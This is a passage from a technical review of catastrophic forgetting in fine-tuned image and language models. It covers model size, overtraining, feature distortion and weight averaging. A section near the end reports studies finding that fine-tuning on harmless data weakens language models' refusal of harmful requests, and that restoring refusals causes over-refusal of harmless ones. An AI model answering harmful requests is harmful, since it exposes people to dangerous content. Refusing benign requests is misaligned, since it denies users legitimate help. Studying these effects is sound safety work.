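Changing the prompt is one way to check whether a model still has an ability it seems to have forgotten. According to Harmon and colleagues, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers which task a prompt calls for but leaves the abilities themselves in place. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost abilities. When Wen and colleagues tested a compressed Qwen model in Swahili, one worked example in the prompt similarly closed most of the gap.

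Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a stricter test with invented biographies, which let them control exactly which facts a model had seen. The model first read about 100,000 fictional people and learned to answer questions about them. When it then trained on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from almost 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

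Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the old facts and tested them on the other half. Even a copy from the end of the new training answered 96% of the test questions correctly. The retraining data did not contain these answers, so the model must have retained them. It had instead lost the ability to use its knowledge for the task. The researchers call this ability task alignment and this kind of loss spurious forgetting.

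Palit and colleagues explain how facts can become unreachable all at once. They trained a model on two groups of fictional people, A and B, and divided the possible answers, such as cities and employers, between the groups. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. The model's recall of facts about group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts. Recall partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, although the data included no one from group A, and then declined slowly.

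Suppose a model scores possible home towns for a person in group A. It gives 5 to Boston, the correct answer, 3 to Chicago, and 2 to Lyon, which belongs to group B's half of the cities. The new training data contain only answers from B's half, and all the questions have similar wording, so the first updates raise those cities' scores for everyone. If the updates add 4 points, Lyon has the highest score, 6, and the model answers incorrectly. Boston still scores higher than Chicago, and subtracting the shared 4 points would restore the correct answer. Further training also changes the scores for individual people, and if Boston's score falls below Chicago's, removing the shared change no longer restores the correct answer.

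If this explanation is correct, subtracting the average change in scores should undo the collapse and leave only the slow decline, and it did so in the model trained on invented biographies. The shared change shrank again during training because the network rescales its internal activations to a fixed size. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, a large shared component made the components that distinguished them too small, so further training reduced the shared component.

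Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text. They removed from each weight matrix the single direction in which fine-tuning had changed it most, because they could not average the model's scores over the many different prompts that the old facts required. Removing that direction restored most of the lost old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some new facts, but the edited model recalled more old facts than a partly trained model that had learned the new ones equally well.

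Loss of access and loss of knowledge can take very different amounts of training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained models on an artificial language in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these. They checked three things:

- whether the models still wrote the omitted forms
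- whether their internal representations still treated the omitted forms as equivalent to the others
- whether they could still use an omitted form earlier in a text to predict what came next

The models soon stopped writing the omitted forms but could still interpret them. Their representations began to deteriorate only after orders of magnitude more training. The time until the models stopped writing the omitted forms was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representations deteriorated was inversely proportional to its square. At a tenth of the learning rate, the first change would take ten times as many steps and the second a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model pretrained on two natural languages and fine-tuned on one.

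When the model cannot produce an answer, the bank's analysts go without it, whether or not the weights still contain it. The difference matters to the developer repairing the model. If the weights still contain the knowledge, a better prompt or some retraining on old questions may recover much of it, including facts that the retraining does not cover. If the knowledge has been erased, the developer has to teach it again from data that contain it.

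Forgotten knowledge may still be in a model even when an attempt to recover it fails. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on real products and their manufacturers, the model did not recover the old facts, even after it had learned every new one. Removing one direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, which shows that the model still held them.

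## Whether smaller models forget more

Most experiments that compared pretrained models of different sizes found that smaller models forget more, as we would expect if models forget because they run out of capacity. But a widely cited study of language models found that larger models forget more, and among image classifiers trained from scratch, size has sometimes made no difference. The results are hard to compare because a large model usually starts out more accurate than a small one and has often seen less data for each of its parameters. Both differences can affect how much a model forgets.

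### Image classifiers

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, compared three vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models) with 5.7, 19.6 and 86.7 million parameters. All three trained first on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million photographs in some 26,000 categories, and then on two tasks in turn. The first task was to tell apart airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the second was to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each task had its own output layer, so the new labels could not simply replace the old ones.

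A model that trains harder on the second task tends to learn more of it and forget more of the first. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore tried several learning rates and tested the models throughout training. For each level of accuracy on the second task, they looked for the highest accuracy a model kept on the first. Larger models did better on this measure. The smallest transformer lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first task while learning the second, and the largest lost less than 0.5%.

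However, the smallest model was already less accurate when fully trained on the first task, scoring 95.3% against the largest model's 99.4%. Its error rate therefore rose from 4.7% to about 11%, or 2.4 times its starting value, while the largest model's rose from 0.6% to at most 1.1%, or 1.8 times. The largest model still did better on this measure, but the gap between the two is much smaller than when forgetting is measured by accuracy lost.

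Among pretrained ResNets with 14 to 62.6 million parameters, larger models also forgot less. Size did not clearly reduce forgetting in ResNets trained from scratch. To check whether pretraining helped only by raising accuracy on the first task, the researchers stopped training the pretrained ResNets on that task once their accuracy matched that of the ResNets trained from scratch. The pretrained ones still forgot less.

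A possible reason is that pretrained networks represent different classes more separately. Ramasesh and colleagues measured the overlap between a network's internal activations for images from the two tasks, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In a 101-layer ResNet, the average overlap was 0.907 after training from scratch and 0.466 with pretraining. Larger pretrained networks had less overlap, but there was no clear trend with size among networks trained from scratch. Training on one task does less damage to another if the two use nearly perpendicular activations, as in the two-weight example. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and the researchers call this a partial explanation.

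People who fine-tune a general model usually care more about what it learned in pretraining than about an earlier small task. The same study also measured how much the transformers forgot from pretraining, by retesting them on ImageNet-21k after training them on either small photographs (CIFAR-10) or house numbers.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After small photographs | After house numbers |
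|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| 19.6 million | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| 86.7 million | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

After training on the house numbers, the smallest model had lost 97% of its accuracy and the largest 37%. The middle model lost the most percentage points, because the smallest had little accuracy to lose. Architecture also mattered. The largest ResNet, with 62.6 million parameters, fell from 44.6% to 0.3% accuracy, ending well below the transformer with 19.6 million parameters.

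In a smaller experiment, language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters learned to predict film reviews and then Wikipedia articles. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text rose with model size. Larger models predict most text better to begin with, so this result alone does not show that they forgot less.

### A formula for forgetting in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured more systematically how size affects forgetting in language models. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text. They then fine-tuned copies of each on 12 kinds of text, such as emails, program code and legal documents, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. In some runs they mixed in up to 5% pretraining data. They did 1,500 runs in total and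 evaluated each model at the point where it best predicted unseen text of the new kind.

They measured forgetting by the rise in loss on pretraining text, and found that one formula described it well:

L_after = L_before + A · D^β / [(1 + Bp) · N]^α + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of new tokens available, and p is the share of pretraining data in the mix. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β separately for each kind of text. Since α and β are positive, forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size.

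For scientific papers from arXiv, A is 1,523, B is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 9 million tokens of these papers without any pretraining data. If N and D are plain counts of parameters and tokens, D^β is about 122 and the numerator is about 186,000. The denominator is about 430,000 for the model with 41 million parameters and about 5.5 million for the model with 1.27 billion, so the fraction is 0.43 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger one.

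Adding E brings the total rise in loss to 0.49 for the small model and 0.09 for the large one. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the small model now typically gives the correct next token of ordinary web text 39% less probability than before, and the large model 9% less. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the change in learning rate rather than to the new text. They explain that pretraining ends with a very low learning rate, and that going back to a higher one undoes some of the benefit even when the model trains only on pretraining data.

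Mixing in pretraining data has the same effect in the formula as enlarging the model. With p at 1%, the factor 1 + Bp is 6.4, so the small model forgets as little as a model with about 264 million parameters would without pretraining data. The fraction drops from 0.43 to 0.11. The table gives the same calculation for two other kinds of text, leaving out E.

| New text (9 million tokens) | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters | 41 million, with 1% pretraining data |
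|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

A small model forgets far less when it trains on Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text, than when it trains on mathematics exercises. With the exercises, including the 1% of old data reduces forgetting more than using a model 31 times as large.

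Bethune and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that a small model has to divide its parameters between old and new text, while a large one has room for both. They did not look inside the models to check this, and other explanations could fit the same curve.

Differences in learning rate may explain part of the gap, since higher rates generally cause more forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned each model at a thirtieth of its highest learning rate in pretraining, which was 0.001 for the three smallest models and 0.0003 for the two largest. The small models therefore trained at more than three times the rate of the large ones. This can't explain all of the gap, because the three smallest models shared a learning rate and the formula still gives 0.43 for 41 million parameters and 0.09 for 334 million.

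The formula is also less informative about large models. For scientific papers, its average error was 0.48% of the loss, or about 0.015 if the loss is around 3. That is tiny compared with the small model's 0.43 but almost half of the large model's 0.03.

Forgetting can also waste much of the computation used for pretraining. According to Bethune and colleagues, the smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress when trained on scientific papers. The larger models lost a smaller share, but their pretraining had used so much more computation that the loss represented more computing time.

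### How full a model is

A model's spare capacity depends on its size and on how much it has already learned. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could store 3 megabytes at most. Researchers use the number of pretraining tokens per parameter as a rough measure of how much of this capacity is used. About 7 to 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation. But small models are cheap to run, so developers often train them on many more, sometimes as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

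In the paper, small models trained on different mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving. None reached a low loss in both languages, so they lacked the capacity for both.

The paper's Spanish experiment fine-tuned models with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. The model that learned Spanish without getting worse at English had been trained on only 20 tokens per parameter. The model that was nearly at capacity had 6 million parameters and had been trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter.

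Two further experiments varied the length of pretraining and the size of the model. Among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained for longer forgot more. When models of different sizes were trained to the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Every model learned Spanish to the target level under a weak penalty, but forgot a lot. Under a strong penalty, the small models and those with long pretraining did not reach the target within 100 passes through the data, so they could learn Spanish but not while keeping their earlier predictions.

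The equal-loss experiment rules out a lower starting loss as the only reason larger models forget less. But a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so it also trains on fewer tokens per parameter. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of less training text. If spare capacity reduces forgetting, both would help, because both leave more of it.

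In another experiment, models with equal pretraining loss learned mathematical text. Larger models again forgot less, whether or not the training mix included old data. But adding old data, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it, reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. Most models in these experiments had at most 46 million parameters. The paper inferred the models' spare capacity from their size and loss, without measuring how much information they had stored.

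### Too much pretraining

Longer pretraining can even make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters whose developers had published versions from different stages of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following them than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on school science questions. The study used the best learning rate for each version, so the difference was not due to a learning rate that suited one version better than the other.

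These versions all came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, which can make a model forget more. The researchers therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. When they fine-tuned these models at a fixed learning rate, longer pretraining again led to more forgetting. Lowering that rate sometimes prevented this, but the model then learned less of the new task.

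They also added random noise to the weights, and the same amount did more harm to models with longer pretraining. Competition for space is a difficult explanation to apply here, because random noise contains nothing for the model to store. The result suggests that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any change. The two explanations would be connected if models become more sensitive because they are nearly full, but the experiments do not show whether that happens.

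Springer and colleagues use a network with two linear layers to show how extra pretraining could backfire. The network learns features one after another, strongest first. Its loss is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's strength in the network and its correct strength. Suppose a weak feature's correct strength is 0.5 for the pretraining task and 1.5 for the new task.

If pretraining stops before the network learns this feature, its strength is zero, which adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the pretraining loss. Fine-tuning in this network cannot create a missing feature, so that loss stays at 0.25. If pretraining continues until the network has learned the feature, the loss from it falls to zero. But fine-tuning can then raise the feature's strength to 1.5, which adds (1.5 − 0.5)², or 1, to the pretraining loss. Longer pretraining therefore improves the original network but makes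 the fine-tuned one worse at the old task. A penalty that keeps the weights near their original values can delay this increase in loss, but it also limits how well the network learns the new task.

OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such harm at up to 3 trillion tokens. This doesn't establish that size protects a model, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for these models, and the harm in OLMo-1B appeared at about 2,500. A model with 7 billion parameters would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach that ratio.

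Ramasesh and colleagues found no such harm in image classifiers, where longer pretraining made models both more accurate and less forgetful. However, they measured how well models remembered a task learned after pretraining, while Springer and colleagues measured how well models kept what they had learned during pretraining. Longer pretraining may help models remember later tasks but make them forget more of what they learned in pretraining.

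### A study that found the opposite

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported that larger models forgot more. They used four sizes of BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual language models, with 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters. Each model learned five writing tasks in turn, including simplifying sentences, explaining how two statements are related and writing headlines. After each task, the researchers measured what share of its original score the model had lost on tests of general abilities. On tests of factual knowledge, the average loss over the five stages rose with model size, from 9.5% for the smallest model to 10.7%, 14.6% and finally 18.4% for the largest.

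The knowledge tests mostly have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The smallest model scored 27.2% before any of the new training, so its score had little room to fall. The largest model started at 33.1%, and both ended close to 25%. Luo and colleagues note this and suggest that larger models may seem to forget more because they start higher.

The reading comprehension tests are more informative because all four models began well above the 25% expected from guessing. The table shows their scores before the new training and after all five tasks. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows what share of its advantage over guessing each model lost.

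| Parameters | Before | After | Share of score lost | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8% | 27.3% | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7% | 30.1% | 29% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 48.3% | 31.4% | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8% | 33.1% | 32% | 66% |

The smallest model lost the smallest share of its score but the largest share of its advantage over guessing. This does not show that larger size reduces forgetting, because the differences are modest and the study used only one order of tasks. All four models also trained at the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

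Earlier instruction training made a larger difference than size in one comparison from the same study. Alpaca is a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that had already learned to follow general instructions. It started only about 2 points ahead of LLaMA on the knowledge tests, but over the five stages it lost an average of 18% of its score, while LLaMA lost 35%. On the reasoning tests, Alpaca lost 8% and LLaMA lost 31%. BLOOMZ, however, forgot more than the same model without instruction training, perhaps because it started with higher scores.

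In a later paper on reinforcement learning, Shenfeld and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues as evidence that larger models resist forgetting better, but Luo and colleagues concluded the opposite.

### Lazy and rich training

Even for networks trained from scratch, researchers disagree about how size affects forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Mirzadeh and colleagues found less forgetting in wider networks, which have more units in each layer, but not in deeper ones, which have more layers. Wenger and colleagues then found that the benefit of width disappeared with longer training. Graldi and colleagues argue that width helps only if it reduces how much the network's features (the outputs of its hidden units) change during training.

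Suppose a network computes its answer f from N features h₁ to h_N:

f = (1/s) · Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ

where s is a scaling factor that the designer chooses. To keep the example simple, let every weight wᵢ be 1 and stay fixed. If a new task requires f to rise by 1, and all features change equally, each must rise by s/N.

With s = √N, each feature must change by 1/√N, which is 0.1 in a network with 100 features and 0.01 in one with 10,000. A very wide network can therefore learn the new task while its features hardly change, which researchers call lazy training. Performance on an old task that uses the same features then drops only slightly. With s = γ₀N, where γ₀ is a constant, each feature must change by γ₀ regardless of the network's width. If γ₀ is large, the features change substantially, which researchers call rich training. As γ₀ approaches zero, training becomes lazy.

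Graldi and colleagues tested both kinds of scaling on image classifiers that learned CIFAR-10 a few categories at a time. They measured forgetting as the relative drop in accuracy, to make networks with different starting accuracies easier to compare. Wider networks forgot less under the lazy scaling, but width made no difference under the rich scaling.

Final accuracy over all the tasks was highest at a γ₀ of about 0.1, and this value was the same for networks of different widths. Above it, forgetting rose sharply and additional width did not help. The laziest training was not the best either, because a network whose features barely change also learns less. When the networks instead learned all the categories at once, richer training and greater width both improved accuracy.

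This may also explain the disagreement about training time. A network that trains longer moves further from its starting weights, so its features change more even if it began in the lazy regime. Graldi and colleagues repeated the experiment by Wenger and colleagues and found that longer training and fairly high learning rates moved the networks away from lazy training.

The same idea may explain why size did not help the ResNets that Ramasesh and colleagues trained from scratch. Those networks trained for 15,000 steps on each task, while the pretrained ones needed 500 or fewer, so their features probably changed much more. The larger ResNets were also deeper, and depth had not helped in the experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues. But depth cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger pretrained ResNets were deeper too and did benefit from size.

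Language models may behave differently, since these tests used small image datasets and randomly initialized networks. Briefly fine-tuning a pretrained language model at a low learning rate resembles lazy training, so greater width might reduce forgetting in that case. Any benefit could shrink with longer training.

### What the comparisons hold equal

No experiment can vary a model's size while keeping everything else the same. If a large and a small language model have the same design and learn from the same kind of text, the large one will normally reach a lower loss with the same number of tokens. Its loss will be lower still with the same number of tokens per parameter, because it then sees more text in total. To make the two models start with equal loss, researchers have to give the large one less text. The main comparisons of pretrained models differ in what they keep equal.

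| Models compared | Ability before new training | Amount of pretraining data | Data per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, 5.7 to 86.7 million parameters | Higher in larger models | Equal | Lower in larger models |
| Language models, 41 million to 1.27 billion | Higher in larger models | Greater for larger models | Roughly equal |
| Language models at equal pretraining loss, mostly up to 46 million | Equal | Smaller for larger models | Lower in larger models |
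| BLOOMZ, 1.1 to 7.1 billion | Higher in larger models | Not controlled | Not controlled |

The comparison by Bethune and colleagues comes closest to holding tokens per parameter constant, with 124 for the smallest model and 79 for the largest. This makes it the best evidence that small models forget more even when they have not seen many more tokens per parameter than large ones. Its weakness is that the larger models started with a lower loss and the largest trained at a lower learning rate. The equal-loss experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* removes the difference in starting loss, but its larger models had seen fewer tokens per parameter. Because the two experiments agree and have different weaknesses, larger language models probably forget less, at least up to about 1 billion parameters.

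A developer choosing between existing models may not need to separate the effects of size and long pretraining, because small models are often trained on the most tokens per parameter. The distinction matters more to someone pretraining a small model that customers will later fine-tune, because stopping pretraining earlier would make the base model slightly worse but might reduce forgetting during fine-tuning.

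Parameter count is still a poor way to choose between models from different families. In the experiment by Paula and colleagues, Gemma forgot much more than two models of about the same size. The bank would learn more by fine-tuning each candidate on a sample of the bank's own documents and testing what that model has forgotten.

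## How fine-tuning weakens robustness and refusal of harmful requests

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that tests on its old tasks would miss. Developers often fine-tune because their data have changed, but the updated model may be less robust to the next change. A language model may also answer harmful requests that it used to refuse.

### How fine-tuning distorts features

In an image classifier, most layers turn the image into features, and an output layer turns the features into an answer. To adapt a pretrained network to a new task, developers usually give it a new, untrained output layer. They can then train only this layer (linear probing) or every layer (full fine-tuning).

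*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts, mostly with a ResNet-50. In one, the network learned to recognise objects in sketches and then had to recognise them in photographs, clip art and paintings. The table shows the average accuracy of both methods and of a third, which trains the output layer first and then the whole network.

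| Training method | Data like the fine-tuning data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A network with one feature shows why full fine-tuning can do worse on shifted data. Suppose the right answer for an input (x₁, x₂) is x₁ + x₂. The network computes the feature h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and answers vh. Pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the new output weight v starts at 0. In all the fine-tuning examples, x₂ is 0. Full fine-tuning then goes as follows:

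1. Because x₂ is always 0, b₂ has no effect on the answers. Its gradient is zero, so it stays at 1.
2. The answers start too low. Gradient descent raises v, and then b₁ as well, since raising either one reduces the error.
3. Training stops when v · b₁ = 1, because every training example is then correct. If the steps are very small, v² and b₁² rise by equal amounts, so training ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27.
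4. For the shifted input (0, 1), the network answers v · b₂, or 0.79, when the right answer is 1.

The output weight v has adjusted to a feature that changed for the training inputs but not for the shifted ones. Training only the output layer leaves the feature intact and raises v to 1, which gives the right answer for both kinds of input. Full fine-tuning from that point changes nothing because the error is already zero, which is why it helps to train the output layer first.

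In real networks, the features still change after the output layer has been trained first, but much less than in full fine-tuning alone. On a set of animal photographs, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning alone moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. When they trained the output layer first, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. As the theory predicts, full fine-tuning alone changed the features of familiar images more than those of shifted images, but only by about an eighth, so the example with one feature exaggerates the difference.

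Stopping training earlier did not solve the problem. Full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone, even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

Full fine-tuning can still work better if the pretrained features are poor. If pretraining had left b₁ at 0.8 in the example, training v alone would give 1.25 for (0, 1), while full fine-tuning would give 0.85, which is closer to 1. Kumar and colleagues found that, with a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted animal photographs, while training only the output layer scored 66%. Full fine-tuning also did better when the shift was very small, scoring 92.3% on a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 82.7% for training only the output layer. Full fine-tuning may therefore do less harm to a small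 model with weak features, though these experiments did not vary model size.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Comparing two ways to adapt a network doesn't show whether either made it less robust than it was before. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, could measure this because they used CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning by matching them to captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged its weights with the original ones:

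θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones. With α = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values.

| Test set | Original | Fine-tuned | Averaged (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
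| ObjectNet (unusual settings) | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles it, but lowered accuracy on the other four sets. The averaged model was more accurate than the other two models on every set. CLIP already had a working output layer when fine-tuning began, so an untrained output layer can't be the only cause of lost robustness.

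A developer who tests only on the new data could easily miss a loss of robustness. When a smaller version of CLIP was fine-tuned at two different learning rates, the ImageNet accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points.

It is surprising that averaging works, because averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting weights gives a network no better than guessing. But a fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two. They can partly explain the gain in the simpler case where only the output layer changes. Averaging the weights is then equivalent to averaging the two models' scores for each answer. The original model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one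 on ImageNet, so the averaged scores tended to favor the answer of whichever model was more accurate on those images.

The method needs a copy of the original weights but doesn't make the final model larger or slower. It also worked on satellite and wildlife photographs, where the original CLIP had scored below 30%. But it cannot help much if the original model also handles the shift badly. Li and colleagues found that CLIP could fail under even mild noise, and made it more robust by training it further on the kind of shift that caused the failure.

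The results are less encouraging for language models. Harmon and colleagues took three fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters and averaged each one's weights with those of the model it came from. Adding even a small share of the original weights worsened the performance of a coding model and one of two reasoning models, severely for the reasoning model. The other reasoning model improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. Harmon and colleagues conclude that merging models does not reliably reduce forgetting.

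Harmon and colleagues suggest that their models' weights had moved further apart than is usual in merging studies, and that two models may be too few to merge, since earlier work often merged eight or more. They also cite a study in which averaging did reduce the forgetting caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) also reports a benefit for a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Averaging its weights from early and late in fine-tuning improved its results on mathematics problems when it could make several attempts. But the average did not include the weights from before fine-tuning, and the test measured the skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the result is weak evidence about whether averaging preserves older abilities.

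### Refusal as something a model can forget

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests from examples of good answers or from human ratings, usually after pretraining. Later training can disturb this behaviour like any other. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of this behaviour as an ordinary case of forgetting, with safety training as the first task and a customer's fine-tuning as the second.

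In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when the training data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 graded the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that received the most harmful grade.

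| Model | Alpaca: before → after | Dolly: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why fine-tuning weakens refusal. The model may forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. In the second case, the new data would teach the model to comply, since every example shows it doing what the user asked.

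The damage can vary even when developers repeat the same procedure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found differences in harmfulness among five similarly fine-tuned models. Counting refusals can also miss a decline in safety, because the few harmful requests a model still answers may get worse answers than before. After fine-tuning on Dolly, GPT-4o mini produced threats and sexual remarks that did not appear in the paper's tests of the original model.

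### Repeated fine-tuning

A model used in a product may be updated several times. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They used LoRA with 5,000 examples per task and tried all six orders. Before and after training, they gave each model 240 harmful requests, and another model judged whether the responses were harmful.

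| Model | Harmful responses before | After three tasks, average | After three tasks, range over six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% |

Every task order left every model less safe than before fine-tuning. The order mattered a great deal for Llama, whose rate of harmful responses rose to only 10.4% when it learned science questions first but averaged 47.7% when it learned them last. Further training did not always raise the rate. In one order, Mistral's fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task.

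Harmful responses rose even when the models learned only code, in three smaller batches, instead of varied tasks. The increase was 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 points for Llama.

Which model lost the most safety depends on the measure, as it does for other kinds of forgetting. Llama's rate of harmful responses rose by 27.7 percentage points and Mistral's by 16.6. But Mistral had responded safely to only 47.9% of the requests before fine-tuning, so its loss was proportionally larger. It lost about 35% of its safe responses, compared with 29% for Llama.

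Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured refusals directly on a separate set of 60 harmful prompts. Averaged over three of the orders, Mistral's refusal rate fell from 72% to 15% after the training, and Llama's fell from 97% to 64%. The models also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful. Llama's refusal rate on these fell from 72.4% to 11.1%. The models seem to have become less inclined to refuse in general, which users with harmless requests would consider an improvement.

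On average, the models lost at most 2.3 points on the tasks they had learned earlier in the sequence. If the bank's developers tested only whether their assistant could still do its work, they would miss the problem and could conclude that the updates had done almost no harm.

Restoring refusals can make a model refuse too much. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 examples of refusals and of helpful answers to harmless requests into the training data for each task, Mistral responded harmfully to only 1.0% of the harmful requests. But it also refused 66.4% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 13.0% in the original model. They also trained the model to match the original model's output scores on the same examples, which preserved much of the original's behavior, including its failures to refuse. This model responded harmfully to 46.7% of the harmful requests and refused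 18.1% of the harmless ones, compared with 52.1% and 13.0% for the original.

### Whether small models lose more

Models with 2 billion parameters can lose refusal behaviour through fine-tuning on harmless data too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems with LoRA and reports that both became substantially less safe. The two models come from different companies and had different safety training, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size. Factors other than size matter, since the average increase in harmful responses ranged from 6 to 28 points across the Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

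*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more direct comparison of sizes, but for training that strengthens refusal. It trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters to resist prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Both became much safer, but they also refused many more ordinary harmless requests. The refusal rate on these requests rose from 5.1% to between 44% and 55% for the smaller model, depending on the version of the training, and from 4.5% to between 32% and 36% for the larger one. The smaller model's refusal behaviour was therefore easier to strengthen. It might also be easier to weaken, but this result is only indirect evidence of that.

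These experiments do not establish that small models lose more of their refusal behaviour than large ones. A fair test would take models of several sizes from one family, all with the same safety training, and fine-tune them on the same harmless data. It would also need to report how often each model refused harmful requests before fine-tuning, since that limits how much refusal behaviour the model can lose.

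## Replay of old or self-generated data

Fine-tuning damages old abilities largely because nothing in the new data rewards the model for keeping them. Developers can change this by mixing old data, or a substitute for it, into the new training, which researchers call replay. It adds a term to the loss:

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

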